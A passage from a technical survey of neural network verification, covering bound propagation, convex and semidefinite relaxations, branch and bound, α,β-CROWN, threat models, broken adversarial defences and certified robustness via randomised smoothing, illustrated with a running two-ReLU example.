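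Star sets have proved easy to adapt to new kinds of input. Tumlin and colleagues use them for video, for networks that operate on graphs, and for uncertainty in the weights caused by rounding them to save memory. In one test, they let every weight in a layer vary by 0.2% of that layer's weight range. Their method proved that 69 of 100 digit images kept the correct label, compared with 13 for an earlier method. *pyNeVer*, by Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, also draws on this line of work, combining techniques from NNV with an approach inspired by ERAN, the software that includes DeepPoly.

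### Simplifying the network instead

All these methods keep the network and simplify the sets of values that pass through it. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) instead simplifies the network itself. It merges neurons to get a smaller network whose output is at least as high as the original's on every input. Any existing verifier can then check the smaller network, and if that network's output never exceeds some limit, neither does the original's.

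Because merging arbitrary neurons would not guarantee this, Elboher and colleagues first split each neuron into as many as four copies, so that each copy has outgoing weights of only one sign and pushes the final output in only one direction. They then merge copies of the same type. For neurons that push the output up, the merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing ones.

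Both ReLUs in the running example push y up. The merging rule needs inputs that are never negative, so one measures x1 and x2 from −1 instead of from 0. The two ReLUs then merge into

2·ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2).

The merged network's output is never below y, but it can reach 8. A verifier checking y < 3.5 might return the input (1, 1), where the merged network outputs 8 and the original outputs 2. This counterexample is spurious, so the next step is to split the merged neuron, which here restores the original network. Merging doesn't help here because the two neurons respond to x2 in opposite ways. It works better in larger networks with many similar neurons, where the spurious counterexample helps determine which merged neurons to split.

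Elboher and colleagues added this step to Marabou and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, where it made the verifier significantly faster in most cases. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) extended the idea to convolutional networks.

### How much can intervals prove?

Intervals require the least computation of these shapes, which makes them attractive for training networks that are easy to verify. The success of such training depends partly on whether suitable networks exist.

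How a function is written affects how hard it is to analyse. Since y never exceeds 2 in the running example, the network 2 − ReLU(2 − y) computes the same outputs. Interval analysis still gives [0, 4] for y, which leads to [−2, 2] for 2 − y, [0, 2] after the new ReLU, and [0, 2] for the output. The extra ReLU makes the bound exact, and interval analysis can now prove both properties. However, this rewriting requires knowing the maximum of y in advance, and the bound can still be loose on smaller input regions. If x1 lies in [0, 0.5], the true maximum is 1.5, but interval analysis still gives 2.

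*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that a suitable ReLU network exists for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs and any error δ > 0. Interval analysis of this one network on any box of inputs gives the function's true range on that box, to within δ at each end. The construction cuts the function horizontally into thin slices and builds a small network for each, using the same capping trick to keep its output within the slice. Only four slices can add to the error, two at each end of the range, so thin slices keep the total small.

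The theorem does not provide a way to find such a network by training, or guarantee that it will be small. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* extends the result to most activation functions used in practice, but its construction grows exponentially. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends the idea to networks that compute with rounded numbers.

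The same three researchers later proved what looks like the opposite in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021). Suppose the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line have alternating labels, and a network should give each point's label to everything less than 1 away. A network with one hidden layer can do this. But for every ReLU network, of any depth, interval analysis cannot prove the label for some interval strictly inside one of the three regions.

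The results are compatible because these regions touch. The network's output has to change sign at −1 and at 1, so it gets arbitrarily close to zero inside the regions. Baader and colleagues' theorem allows an error of δ, and near the boundary any fixed δ is enough to make the interval include the wrong sign. Shrinking the regions to a radius of 0.99 opens small gaps between them. A continuous function can then be exactly 1 or −1 throughout each region and change sign in the gaps. With δ = 0.5, the theorem gives a network for which intervals prove every label.

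A second limit applies even when there are gaps, but only to networks with one hidden layer. If points with alternating labels are 2 apart, and the network must be provably robust within a radius α of each, it cannot correctly classify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points. For α = 0.5, that is nine points. Baader and colleagues' construction avoids this limit by using more layers.

Mirman and colleagues argue that their results help explain why provably robust networks are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. This seems only partly right, because a suitable deep network exists when a gap separates regions with different labels. In those cases, the obstacle must be the network's size or the difficulty of finding it by training.

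### Checking the verifier's own rules

A mistake in a single ReLU rule can invalidate every proof that uses it. Researchers used to prove their rules sound by hand and implement them in large programs where the mathematics was hard to separate from the code. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small programming language for writing such rules. The user declares what each neuron's shape should guarantee and how each operation computes a new shape from old ones. DeepPoly takes 13 lines in this language, compared with thousands of lines of C in an existing implementation.

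The short form also makes automatic checking possible. ConstraintFlow turns each rule into a logical formula and passes it to Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver. For DeepPoly's ReLU rule, the solver must show that whenever l ≤ z ≤ u and l < 0 < u,

0 ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

If someone left out the constant part of the upper bound and wrote r ≤ uz/(u − l), the solver could refute the rule with l = −2, u = 2 and z = 1, where r is 1 but the supposed upper bound is 0.5. SMT solvers struggled to verify networks, but they are useful for checking the rules that verifiers rely on, because each rule involves only a few quantities.

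Back-substitution is harder to check because the number of steps depends on the network. The user supplies a statement that should remain true throughout, such as "the current expression is a lower bound on this neuron". The solver checks that it holds at the start and that each step preserves it, as program verifiers have long done for loops.

A rule also has to be sound for every possible network, and no solver can check them all. In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) use a "symbolic" network, which represents only the neurons that a rule can involve and leaves their values and connections unspecified. A proof for the symbolic network then holds for networks of any architecture, including ones with millions of weights.

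These specifications describe a verifier that works one neuron at a time, which would be far too slow in practice. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) therefore translates them into operations on whole arrays of numbers. But the soundness proofs cover only the mathematical rules, and a correct rule can still be implemented incorrectly, as SoundnessBench showed.

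## Bounding the worst case: relaxation, duality and branch and bound

Researchers in optimisation ask how badly a network can violate a property. To check y < 2.5 in the running example, they maximise y over all permitted inputs and compare the maximum with 2.5. For a classifier, they maximise each wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. The classifier is locally robust if every one of these maxima is negative.

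Finding the exact maximum is usually too hard, but one can bound it from both sides. The output at any permitted input is a lower bound on the maximum, so attacks supply lower bounds. Over-approximations supply upper bounds. An upper bound below 2.5 proves the property, and a single permitted input with an output of 2.5 or more refutes it. Most of the work in this area has gone into tightening the upper bounds without making them much slower to compute.

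### An exact encoding

A mixed-integer linear program maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express a ReLU in this form by adding a switch a, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. If z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then r = ReLU(z) exactly when

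- r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z
- r ≤ u·a
- r ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1.

When a = 1, the last inequality becomes r ≤ z, and since r ≥ z, r must equal z. When a = 0, the inequality r ≤ u·a becomes r ≤ 0, so r = 0. A general-purpose solver can then search over the switches.

The bounds l and u strongly affect the speed of verification. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is always active or always inactive and needs no switch. Tjeng and colleagues compute rough bounds with interval arithmetic, then solve a linear program for a tighter bound only where it could still help. For one classifier of handwritten digits, this preparation took an average of 3.4 seconds per image and the search took 0.08 seconds. At least half of the images needed no branching. When they computed the bounds for all possible images instead of only those near the given one, the average total rose to 58 seconds.

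Their verifier handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs and was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that fools a classifier. For one digit classifier at δ = 0.1, it found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved the classifier robust on the rest. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that the method is fast on networks trained to be easy to verify but much slower on normally trained ones.

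### Relaxing the switch

The switches make the problem hard. If each switch *a* may take any value between 0 and 1, only linear constraints remain, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. This relaxation keeps every true solution and adds some false ones, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum.

One can then eliminate a. Raising a loosens the limit r ≤ u·a but tightens the limit r ≤ z − l(1 − a), so r can be largest when the two limits are equal. Solving for a at that point gives

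r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the upper line in DeepPoly and star sets. Together with r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, it encloses the ReLU's graph in a triangle. Tjeng and colleagues note that this is the relaxation Rüdiger Ehlers published in 2017 for the verifier Planet.

In the running example, this relaxation lets y reach 3, for instance at the input (1, 0) with both switches at 0.75.

### Why a solver may stop early

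DeepPoly's back-substitution already showed that the relaxation allows no more than 3. The calculation amounts to adding up three constraints:

- r1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1
- r2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1
- x1 ≤ 1.

One can multiply each inequality by any non-negative number before adding. A dual solution is a list of such multipliers for which the sum bounds the output, and the dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the tightest bound.

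Worse multipliers still give a true bound. Replacing x1 ≤ 1 with z1 ≤ 2 and z2 ≤ 2, each multiplied by 0.5, gives y ≤ 4, the same bound as interval arithmetic. A solver that starts with these multipliers and moves 60% of the way towards the best ones reaches y ≤ 3.4, and it can stop there if the user only wants to prove y < 3.5. A solver that instead works directly on the relaxed maximisation and stops early at, say, y = 2.4 has proved no upper bound on y, because it might have found a higher value by continuing.

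Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used this freedom to avoid running a linear programming solver. They wanted to compute bounds repeatedly while training a network, so each bound had to take very little computation. They found that a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces a valid dual solution. The pass starts with the weights on the output and carries them back layer by layer. At an undecided ReLU, it multiplies a weight that requires an upper bound on r by u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line. It multiplies a weight that requires a lower bound by a slope α, which can be anything from 0 to 1 because r ≥ αz for every such α.

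To bound y from below in the running example, one adds r1 ≥ αz1 and r2 ≥ αz2 to get

y ≥ 2α·x1 ≥ −2α.

Wong and Kolter fix α at u/(u − l), which keeps the calculation simple. Here α is 0.5, so their method gives y ≥ −1. They use the same procedure to compute l and u for each inner layer in turn.

### The same bounds from different fields

The zonotope method DeepZ also gave y ≥ −1. With α = 0, the formula gives y ≥ 0, the same bound as DeepPoly. Salman and colleagues explain why these bounds agree by showing that several methods from different fields solve the same relaxation with the same slopes.

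| Slope of the lower line | Methods | Range of y in the example |
|---|---|---|
| u/(u − l), parallel to the upper line | DeepZ, Fast-Lin, Wong and Kolter's backward pass | [−1, 3] |
| 0 or 1, chosen for each ReLU from l and u | DeepPoly, CROWN | [0, 3] |

Machine learning researchers derived Fast-Lin and CROWN in 2018 by passing linear bounds through the network. DeepZ and DeepPoly came from abstract interpretation, and Wong and Kolter started from the dual of a linear program.

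These equivalences apply to the bounds for ReLU networks. The programs differ in other ways; for example, DeepZ and DeepPoly account for floating-point rounding. The equivalence with zonotopes holds for DeepZ's ReLU rule but not for AI2's, which is looser. Wong and Kolter's general dual allows any α between 0 and 1, so it matches Fast-Lin only with their fixed choice of slope, and it matches CROWN if it uses CROWN's slopes.

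Salman and colleagues also proved that duality cannot improve on the relaxation. For most common nonlinear functions, including the ReLU, the best multipliers give exactly the relaxed maximum. Taking the dual of the exact problem instead, as some researchers had done, gives the same value. In the running example, all of these methods give a bound of 3.

### How much each ReLU's triangle gives away

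The triangle is the tightest convex shape that contains the graph of a single ReLU. The quick methods might still have performed badly only because they solved the relaxation approximately. To test this, Salman and colleagues solved it exactly, with a separate linear program for every bound on every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

The table shows some of their results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each, as percentages of test digits on which the network is wrong or not robust. Tjeng and colleagues' exact method, with a limit of an hour per problem, gives the range for the true percentage. The last two columns give upper bounds on that percentage.

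| How the network was trained | δ | True figure | Triangle relaxation, solved exactly | Wong and Kolter's quick bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

Solving the relaxation exactly improved the bound by about ten percentage points for the network trained on adversarial examples, but the bound was still at least 27 points too high. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It hardly affects the third network, whose training had already made the relaxation nearly tight.

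They also estimated the largest δ for which each classifier is robust around ten digit images. For networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the smallest δ at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest δ that the relaxation could prove safe. The whole gap cannot be attributed to the relaxation, because a stronger attack might have succeeded at a smaller δ.

### Getting past the barrier

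The triangle discards information about how different quantities depend on each other. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, keep some of it by writing the ReLU as

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r(r − z) = 0.

The equation means that r is either 0 or z. These conditions are exact but hard to solve because they contain products of variables. The relaxation replaces each number with a vector and each product with a dot product. Taking the dot product with a fixed unit vector e turns a vector back into a number. Ordinary numbers are the special case in which all the vectors are multiples of e. The matrix of all the dot products is positive semidefinite, and semidefinite programming can optimise over such matrices efficiently.

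Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate their method with the same two ReLUs as in the running example. One can work out the bound by hand:

1. The input limits become x1² ≤ 1 and x2² ≤ 1, so the vectors for x1 and x2 have length at most 1.
2. The equation r(r − z) = 0 makes r perpendicular to r − z. This puts r on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to z, so the value of r is at most half the sum of z's value and z's length.
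3. Adding the two ReLUs, y is at most the value of x1 plus half the combined length of z1 and z2.
4. Since z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, the squares of their lengths add up to at most 4. Their combined length is therefore at most 2√2.

So y ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which proves y < 2.5 without splitting into cases. The triangle relaxation gives 3 because, in effect, it allows z1 and z2 to have length 2 at the same time.

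The gain can be large on real networks. Raghunathan and colleagues tested a four-layer digit classifier, trained on adversarial examples, on 1,000 images at δ = 0.1. The semidefinite relaxation failed to verify 18% of the images, and the linear one failed to verify any. An attack succeeded on 9%. Both relaxations used interval arithmetic for the inner layers, so a linear relaxation with better inner bounds would have done better. On a network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, the semidefinite relaxation failed on 20% of the images and the linear one on 22%. The semidefinite method took about 25 minutes per image and the linear one about five.

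*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a relaxation that still treats each ReLU separately but also uses the inputs to the sum z. In the running example, x1 ≤ 1, so x1 + x2 ≤ 1 + x2. Since 1 + x2 is never negative, r1 ≤ 1 + x2. By the same reasoning, r2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these gives y ≤ 2, the true maximum. The triangle relaxation gives a looser bound because it constrains r1 and r2 using only z1 and z2. A ReLU with many inputs can have exponentially many inequalities of this kind, so the method searches for useful ones and adds only those. On standard benchmark networks, a fast version of the method outperformed even the exact solution of the triangle relaxation.

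### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a problem into cases and bounds each of them. It discards a case if the bound proves the property there, and splits it again if not. In the running example, the triangle relaxation for the whole problem gives 3, so y < 2.5 remains open. One can then split on the sign of x1 + x2:

- If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then r1 = 0 and y = r2, which the relaxation bounds by 2.
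- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then r1 = x1 + x2. The second ReLU is still undecided, and the relaxation still gives 3.

The second of these cases needs another split, on the sign of x1 − x2:

- If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then r2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.

This leaves three cases, each bounded by 2, so y < 2.5 holds.

The solver in the earlier illustration of clause learning went through much the same cases. It assumed y ≥ 2.5 and looked for a contradiction, which it found by deriving y ≤ 2, the same step as bounding a case by 2. Rudy Bunel and colleagues proposed branch and bound as a unified view of complete verification in 2018. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, describe both SMT-based verifiers and those built on bound propagation as instances of it. In an SMT-based verifier, choosing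 a ReLU's state is the branching step, and the theory solver does the bounding. Clause learning is an addition to this scheme, since basic branch and bound does not record why a case failed.

Branch and bound can also split the range of an input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a version that chooses the input using the linear bound from the previous step. In the running example that bound is y ≤ x1 + 2, which suggests splitting x1. The triangle relaxation then gives upper bounds on y of about 1.33 for x1 in [−1, 0], 1.8 for [0, 0.5] and 2.4 for [0.5, 1], so three pieces are enough to prove y < 2.5, whereas repeatedly halving the range of x2 would take four. Splitting inputs works well for controllers with few inputs, but an image has thousands of pixels, and halving the range of one pixel rarely changes the bound much.

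### α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines these ideas in a form that suits graphics processors. Its first improvement over CROWN is to optimise the slopes α instead of fixing them by a rule. The best slope depends on the property. In the running example, α = 0 proves that y is never negative, but proving that y is never less than 2·x1 takes α = 1. DeepPoly chooses a slope before considering the property, so it can prove only one of these. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks, until the bound is good enough or stops improving.

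The β in the name refers to multipliers for the constraints that branching adds. In the case where both ReLUs are active, y = 2·x1. Over the full range of inputs, 2·x1 can be as low as −2, but in this case z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, so x1 cannot be negative. Ordinary bound propagation ignores these two conditions. To include them, one can subtract non-negative multiples of z1 and z2, which can only lower the result:

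y ≥ 2·x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2).

The bound is −2 when β1 = β2 = 0, −1 when both are 0.5, and 0 when both are 1. Gradient ascent can find good values for these too. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this removes the need to solve a linear program for every case.

Duality guarantees that any α between 0 and 1 and any non-negative β give a valid bound, apart from rounding errors, so the optimisation can be approximate. The remaining work is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly. The software can process up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one batch.

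According to Davis and colleagues, α,β-CROWN first tries an attack, then computes bounds without splitting, and starts branch and bound only if both fail. Ladner and colleagues report that it also uses cutting planes and, for smaller networks, Tjeng and colleagues' exact encoding, with inner bounds from the optimised slopes. Cutting planes are extra constraints that remove false solutions from the relaxation without removing true ones. Some of the tool's cutting planes come from the ruled-out combinations of ReLU states described earlier.

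Memory is a practical limit on branch and bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the stored slopes take up the most space, more than the network's weights. They tried two ways of dividing the work between two graphics processors. Splitting only the storage of the weights reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and did not change the bounds. Splitting the computation as well halved the memory but required interval arithmetic for some inner layers. The bounds remained sound, but some were looser by about 750 on a six-layer network.

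### Choosing where to split

A poor choice of split can double the work without improving any bound. Verifiers have mostly relied on hand-written rules for this choice, but Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019) learned one from data in *Optimization and Abstraction*. Their verifier, Charon, starts each region of inputs with a gradient-based attack. If the attack fails, a learned policy uses the point where it ended, how close it came to a counterexample, how steep the network is there and the size of the region. From these, the policy selects intervals or zonotopes for an attempted proof, and how many of them to keep separate. If the proof fails too, the policy chooses where to split the region in two, and Charon repeats the process on each part.

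Anderson and colleagues tuned the policy on only 12 properties of an ACAS Xu network, using Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial is slow. They then applied it to image classifiers. On 585 robustness problems, Charon solved 16.6 times as many as Reluplex and 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, which also splits the input region but by a fixed rule. Charon found 123 counterexamples, Reluplex found one and ReluVal found none, so the attack clearly helped. The evidence for the learned policy is less direct, because although ReluVal solved only 35% to 70% as many problems as Charon on properties that were true, it also uses a different kind of enclosure, which could explain part of the difference.

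Charon is not quite complete. An attack can miss a counterexample however small the region becomes, so the basic procedure might never stop. To guarantee that it stops, Charon also counts an input as a counterexample if the correct label scores highest by no more than a small chosen margin. Some of these inputs are not real counterexamples, but Charon's proofs remain sound.

Davis and colleagues use extra computation, rather than training, to choose which ReLU to split. The standard rule in α,β-CROWN shortlists some ReLUs, tries splitting each one and compares the resulting bounds. Their method, lookahead branching, tries two splits in a row, because a split that looks good at first may lead to harder cases later. SAT solvers and mixed-integer solvers have long used similar strategies. Looking two splits ahead is slow, so the method does it only near the start of the search, where a bad choice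 affects the most cases, and then returns to the standard rule.

In Marabou, the method scores a split by how many other ReLUs it settles. If a split settles a ReLUs in one case and b in the other, its score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

Settling five in each case scores about 2.3, while settling nine in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because a case with little settled may remain almost as hard as the original problem.

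Davis and colleagues added lookahead to both Marabou and α,β-CROWN. Their headline result of 57% more problems solved comes from one Marabou benchmark, where the number rose from 30 to 47 out of 235. Of the eight other lookahead settings they tried there, four solved 36 and four solved between 39 and 47. On Marabou's digit classifiers, with 500 problems each, lookahead solved between three fewer and 11 more. With lookahead, α,β-CROWN solved 619 of 1,072 problems instead of 617, but problems that needed branch and bound took about 15–24% less time on average. Lookahead helps most when the search is long. It cut Marabou's time on one hard problem from 538 seconds to 66, but raised it on an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

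## Guarantees against an attacker: threat models and certified robustness

Every proof described so far covers a set of inputs that somebody chose in advance. Computer security researchers examine that choice by asking who might supply the inputs, what that person wants and what they can change.

### Stating what the attacker can do

A threat model is a precise answer to these questions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A malware author, for instance, wants a classifier to label the malware harmless, and gains nothing if the classifier flags a harmless program. This attacker can rewrite as much of the malware as they like, provided it still does its damage. For images, researchers usually limit the size of the change instead. In the verification problem, the attacker's capabilities determine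 P and their goals determine Q.

Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs' 1883 principle of assuming that the attacker knows how the system works and keeping secret only something small and easy to replace, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues ask the same of anyone who defends a neural network. A defence may draw fresh random numbers for each input, but a fixed random vector added to every output is a poor secret, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A proof meets Kerckhoffs' standard because it covers every input in P, whatever the attacker knows and however they search.

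An attacker who knows the defence will design an attack for it, so Carlini and colleagues see little value in tests that use only existing attacks with their usual settings.

### Defences that did not last

Suppose someone defends the alarm from the running example by rounding x1 and x2 to one decimal place before they reach the network. The output is now flat almost everywhere, so an attack that follows its slope no longer works. But (0.5, 0) is still a counterexample, because the alarm still fails to sound there.

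Many published defences worked in roughly this way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on making the slope useless to an attacker. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set for the attacker. The stronger of the other two was training on adversarial examples, which kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The study excluded two accepted defences that came with proofs.

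Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences whose designers had tried such tests. By March 2025, researchers had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this work, because each defence needs an attack tailored to it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave the job to AI agents. The best agent succeeded against 21% of 51 real implementations in March 2025, and current agents would probably do better.

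A defender has to rule out every attack, including those nobody has invented yet, so this record created a demand for proofs.

### ReluVal and Neurify

A security group at Columbia University built two early verifiers. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the attacker can choose any value within a stated range for each input. For example, the pilot of an intruding aircraft might fly at any speed between 0 and 500 mph. The paper's verifier, ReluVal, improves on interval analysis by keeping formulas instead of numbers for as long as it can. In the running example, if x1 lies in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5], both ReLUs are always active. ReluVal can then add x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 to get 2·x1, which gives the exact range [1, 2] instead of the [0, 3] that plain interval analysis gives.

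When a ReLU could be active or inactive, ReluVal falls back on plain intervals, so it gets [0, 4] over the full range of inputs. It then splits the range of x2 at zero, which lowers the upper bound to 3 in each half and proves y < 3.5. ReluVal chooses to split the input with the most influence on the output. If the output only rises or only falls as an input grows, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range.

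Wang and colleagues also tested both ReluVal and a well-known attack on 40 false properties of the ACAS Xu networks. ReluVal found counterexamples to all 40. The attack found counterexamples to 24 when it started from 50 random inputs, and to six when it started from ten.

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced Neurify a few months later. Neurify bounds each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines, as DeepZ does, and so gets [−1, 3] for the running example. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, it splits on the undecided ReLUs that most influence the output, instead of on the inputs.

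ReluVal and Neurify were much faster than Reluplex, but the gains varied widely. Reluplex took days to check the property about a distant, slow intruder, while ReluVal took about four hours and Neurify less than eight minutes. Across 15 properties, ReluVal was 200 times faster on average, with gains ranging from almost nothing to 24,580 times. ReluVal can also check its pieces in parallel, which is hard to do with an SMT solver. Wang and colleagues report a 5,000-fold speed-up for Neurify, calling it an average in one place and a maximum in another. The individual gains range from about seven times to nearly 149,000. Faster tools have since overtaken both verifiers, and neither is among the seven ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

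In Neurify's tests on a self-driving car network with more than 10,000 ReLUs, the results depended heavily on the threat model. The property required the steering angle to stay within 30 degrees of its original value. Neurify found a counterexample for all ten images tested when an attacker could change every pixel separately by up to 10 brightness levels, but it proved all ten safe when the attacker could only brighten or darken the whole image by up to 10 levels.

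Wang and colleagues also used Neurify to check three Android malware classifiers, each of which takes 545,334 features as input. They tested whether an attacker could make a malicious app look harmless just by adding permissions, which doesn't change what the app does. With an hour per case, Neurify either proved that this was impossible or found a violation in 479 of 500 cases for the smallest network and 324 of 500 for the largest. It is unclear how many of these were proofs, because two tables in the paper swap the counts of safe and violated cases.

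### A defence borrowed from privacy

Differential privacy comes from research on databases. It limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, by adding random noise to the calculation. A randomised calculation A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one row, and any set S of possible results,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

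When ε and δ are small, changing one row barely affects the probability of any result.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) connects robustness to differential privacy, which limits how much a small change to a database can affect the output of a computation. Robustness requires a similar limit, with the image as the database and its pixels as the rows. Machine learning researchers had used differential privacy to protect training data, but Lecuyer and colleagues used it to protect predictions. Their defence, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer, runs the network many times and averages each label's score.

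The averages obey the same inequality as the probabilities. Suppose the winning label has an average score of s and its closest rival has t. An attacker who stays within the size limit can lower s to no less than (s − δ)/e^ε and raise t to no more than e^ε·t + δ. The label therefore cannot change if

s > e^(2ε)·t + (1 + e^ε)·δ.

If ε = 0.5, δ = 0 and there are only two labels, whose scores add up to 1, the winning label needs an average score above 0.73.

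Privacy researchers had also proved that a differentially private result stays differentially private under any further processing. The guarantee therefore carries through all the layers after the noise, and nobody has to compute bounds for them. This allowed Lecuyer and colleagues to certify Inception, a large classifier for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They put a small noise-adding network in front of Inception and adjusted Inception itself only briefly.

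PixelDP reached 60% certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 0.1 in the 2-norm, and lost about nine percentage points of ordinary accuracy on each. The 2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, with pixel values here running from 0 to 1.

### Randomised smoothing

PixelDP's formula understated how robust its networks were. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) improved the guarantee using Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then found the best possible guarantee for this kind of noise.

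Their method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To label x, one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, many times over, and g returns the label that f gives most often. Suppose there are two classes and f gives the winning label with probability p, which is more than one half. Then g gives the same label to every input whose 2-norm distance from x is less than

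R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The proof imagines the worst f that is consistent with p:

1. An attacker moves x by a distance r, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it.
2. The move does most damage if f has a flat boundary at right angles to it, with the winning label on the near side. This follows from an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests.
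3. For f to give the winning label with probability p, this boundary has to be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x.
4. After the move, the distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, so the probability of the winning label is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With the numbers above, a move of 1 lowers the probability from 0.99 to about 0.63, and a move of 1.16 lowers it to one half. Because the worst-case f is a possible classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. For the same σ and p, PixelDP's formula gives a radius of about 0.28.

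The alarm in the running example is close to this worst case. Around (0.8, 0) it sounds when x1 is above 0.5, so its boundary is flat and 0.3 away from that point. With σ = 0.1, that distance is three standard deviations, so p is about 0.9987 and R is 0.3, the true distance to the boundary.

### What the smoothed guarantee covers

The certificate applies only to g. The original network f may still have adversarial examples very close to x, so a user who certifies g and then runs f has no guarantee.

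The certificate also depends on sampling, because nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues guess the winning label from 100 noisy copies of the image, then use 100,000 more to estimate a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A deterministic proof, such as one from Neurify or α,β-CROWN, has no such error rate, although a bug can still make it wrong.

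Users can raise the confidence by taking more samples, but the radius grows slowly. If all noisy copies get the same label, the largest certifiable radius at 99.9% confidence is about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes images harder to recognise.

In return, the theorem assumes nothing about f. Deterministic methods had not worked on full-size ImageNet photographs, but Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100. But g abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause it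 to abstain with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius.

### Certified results in 2026

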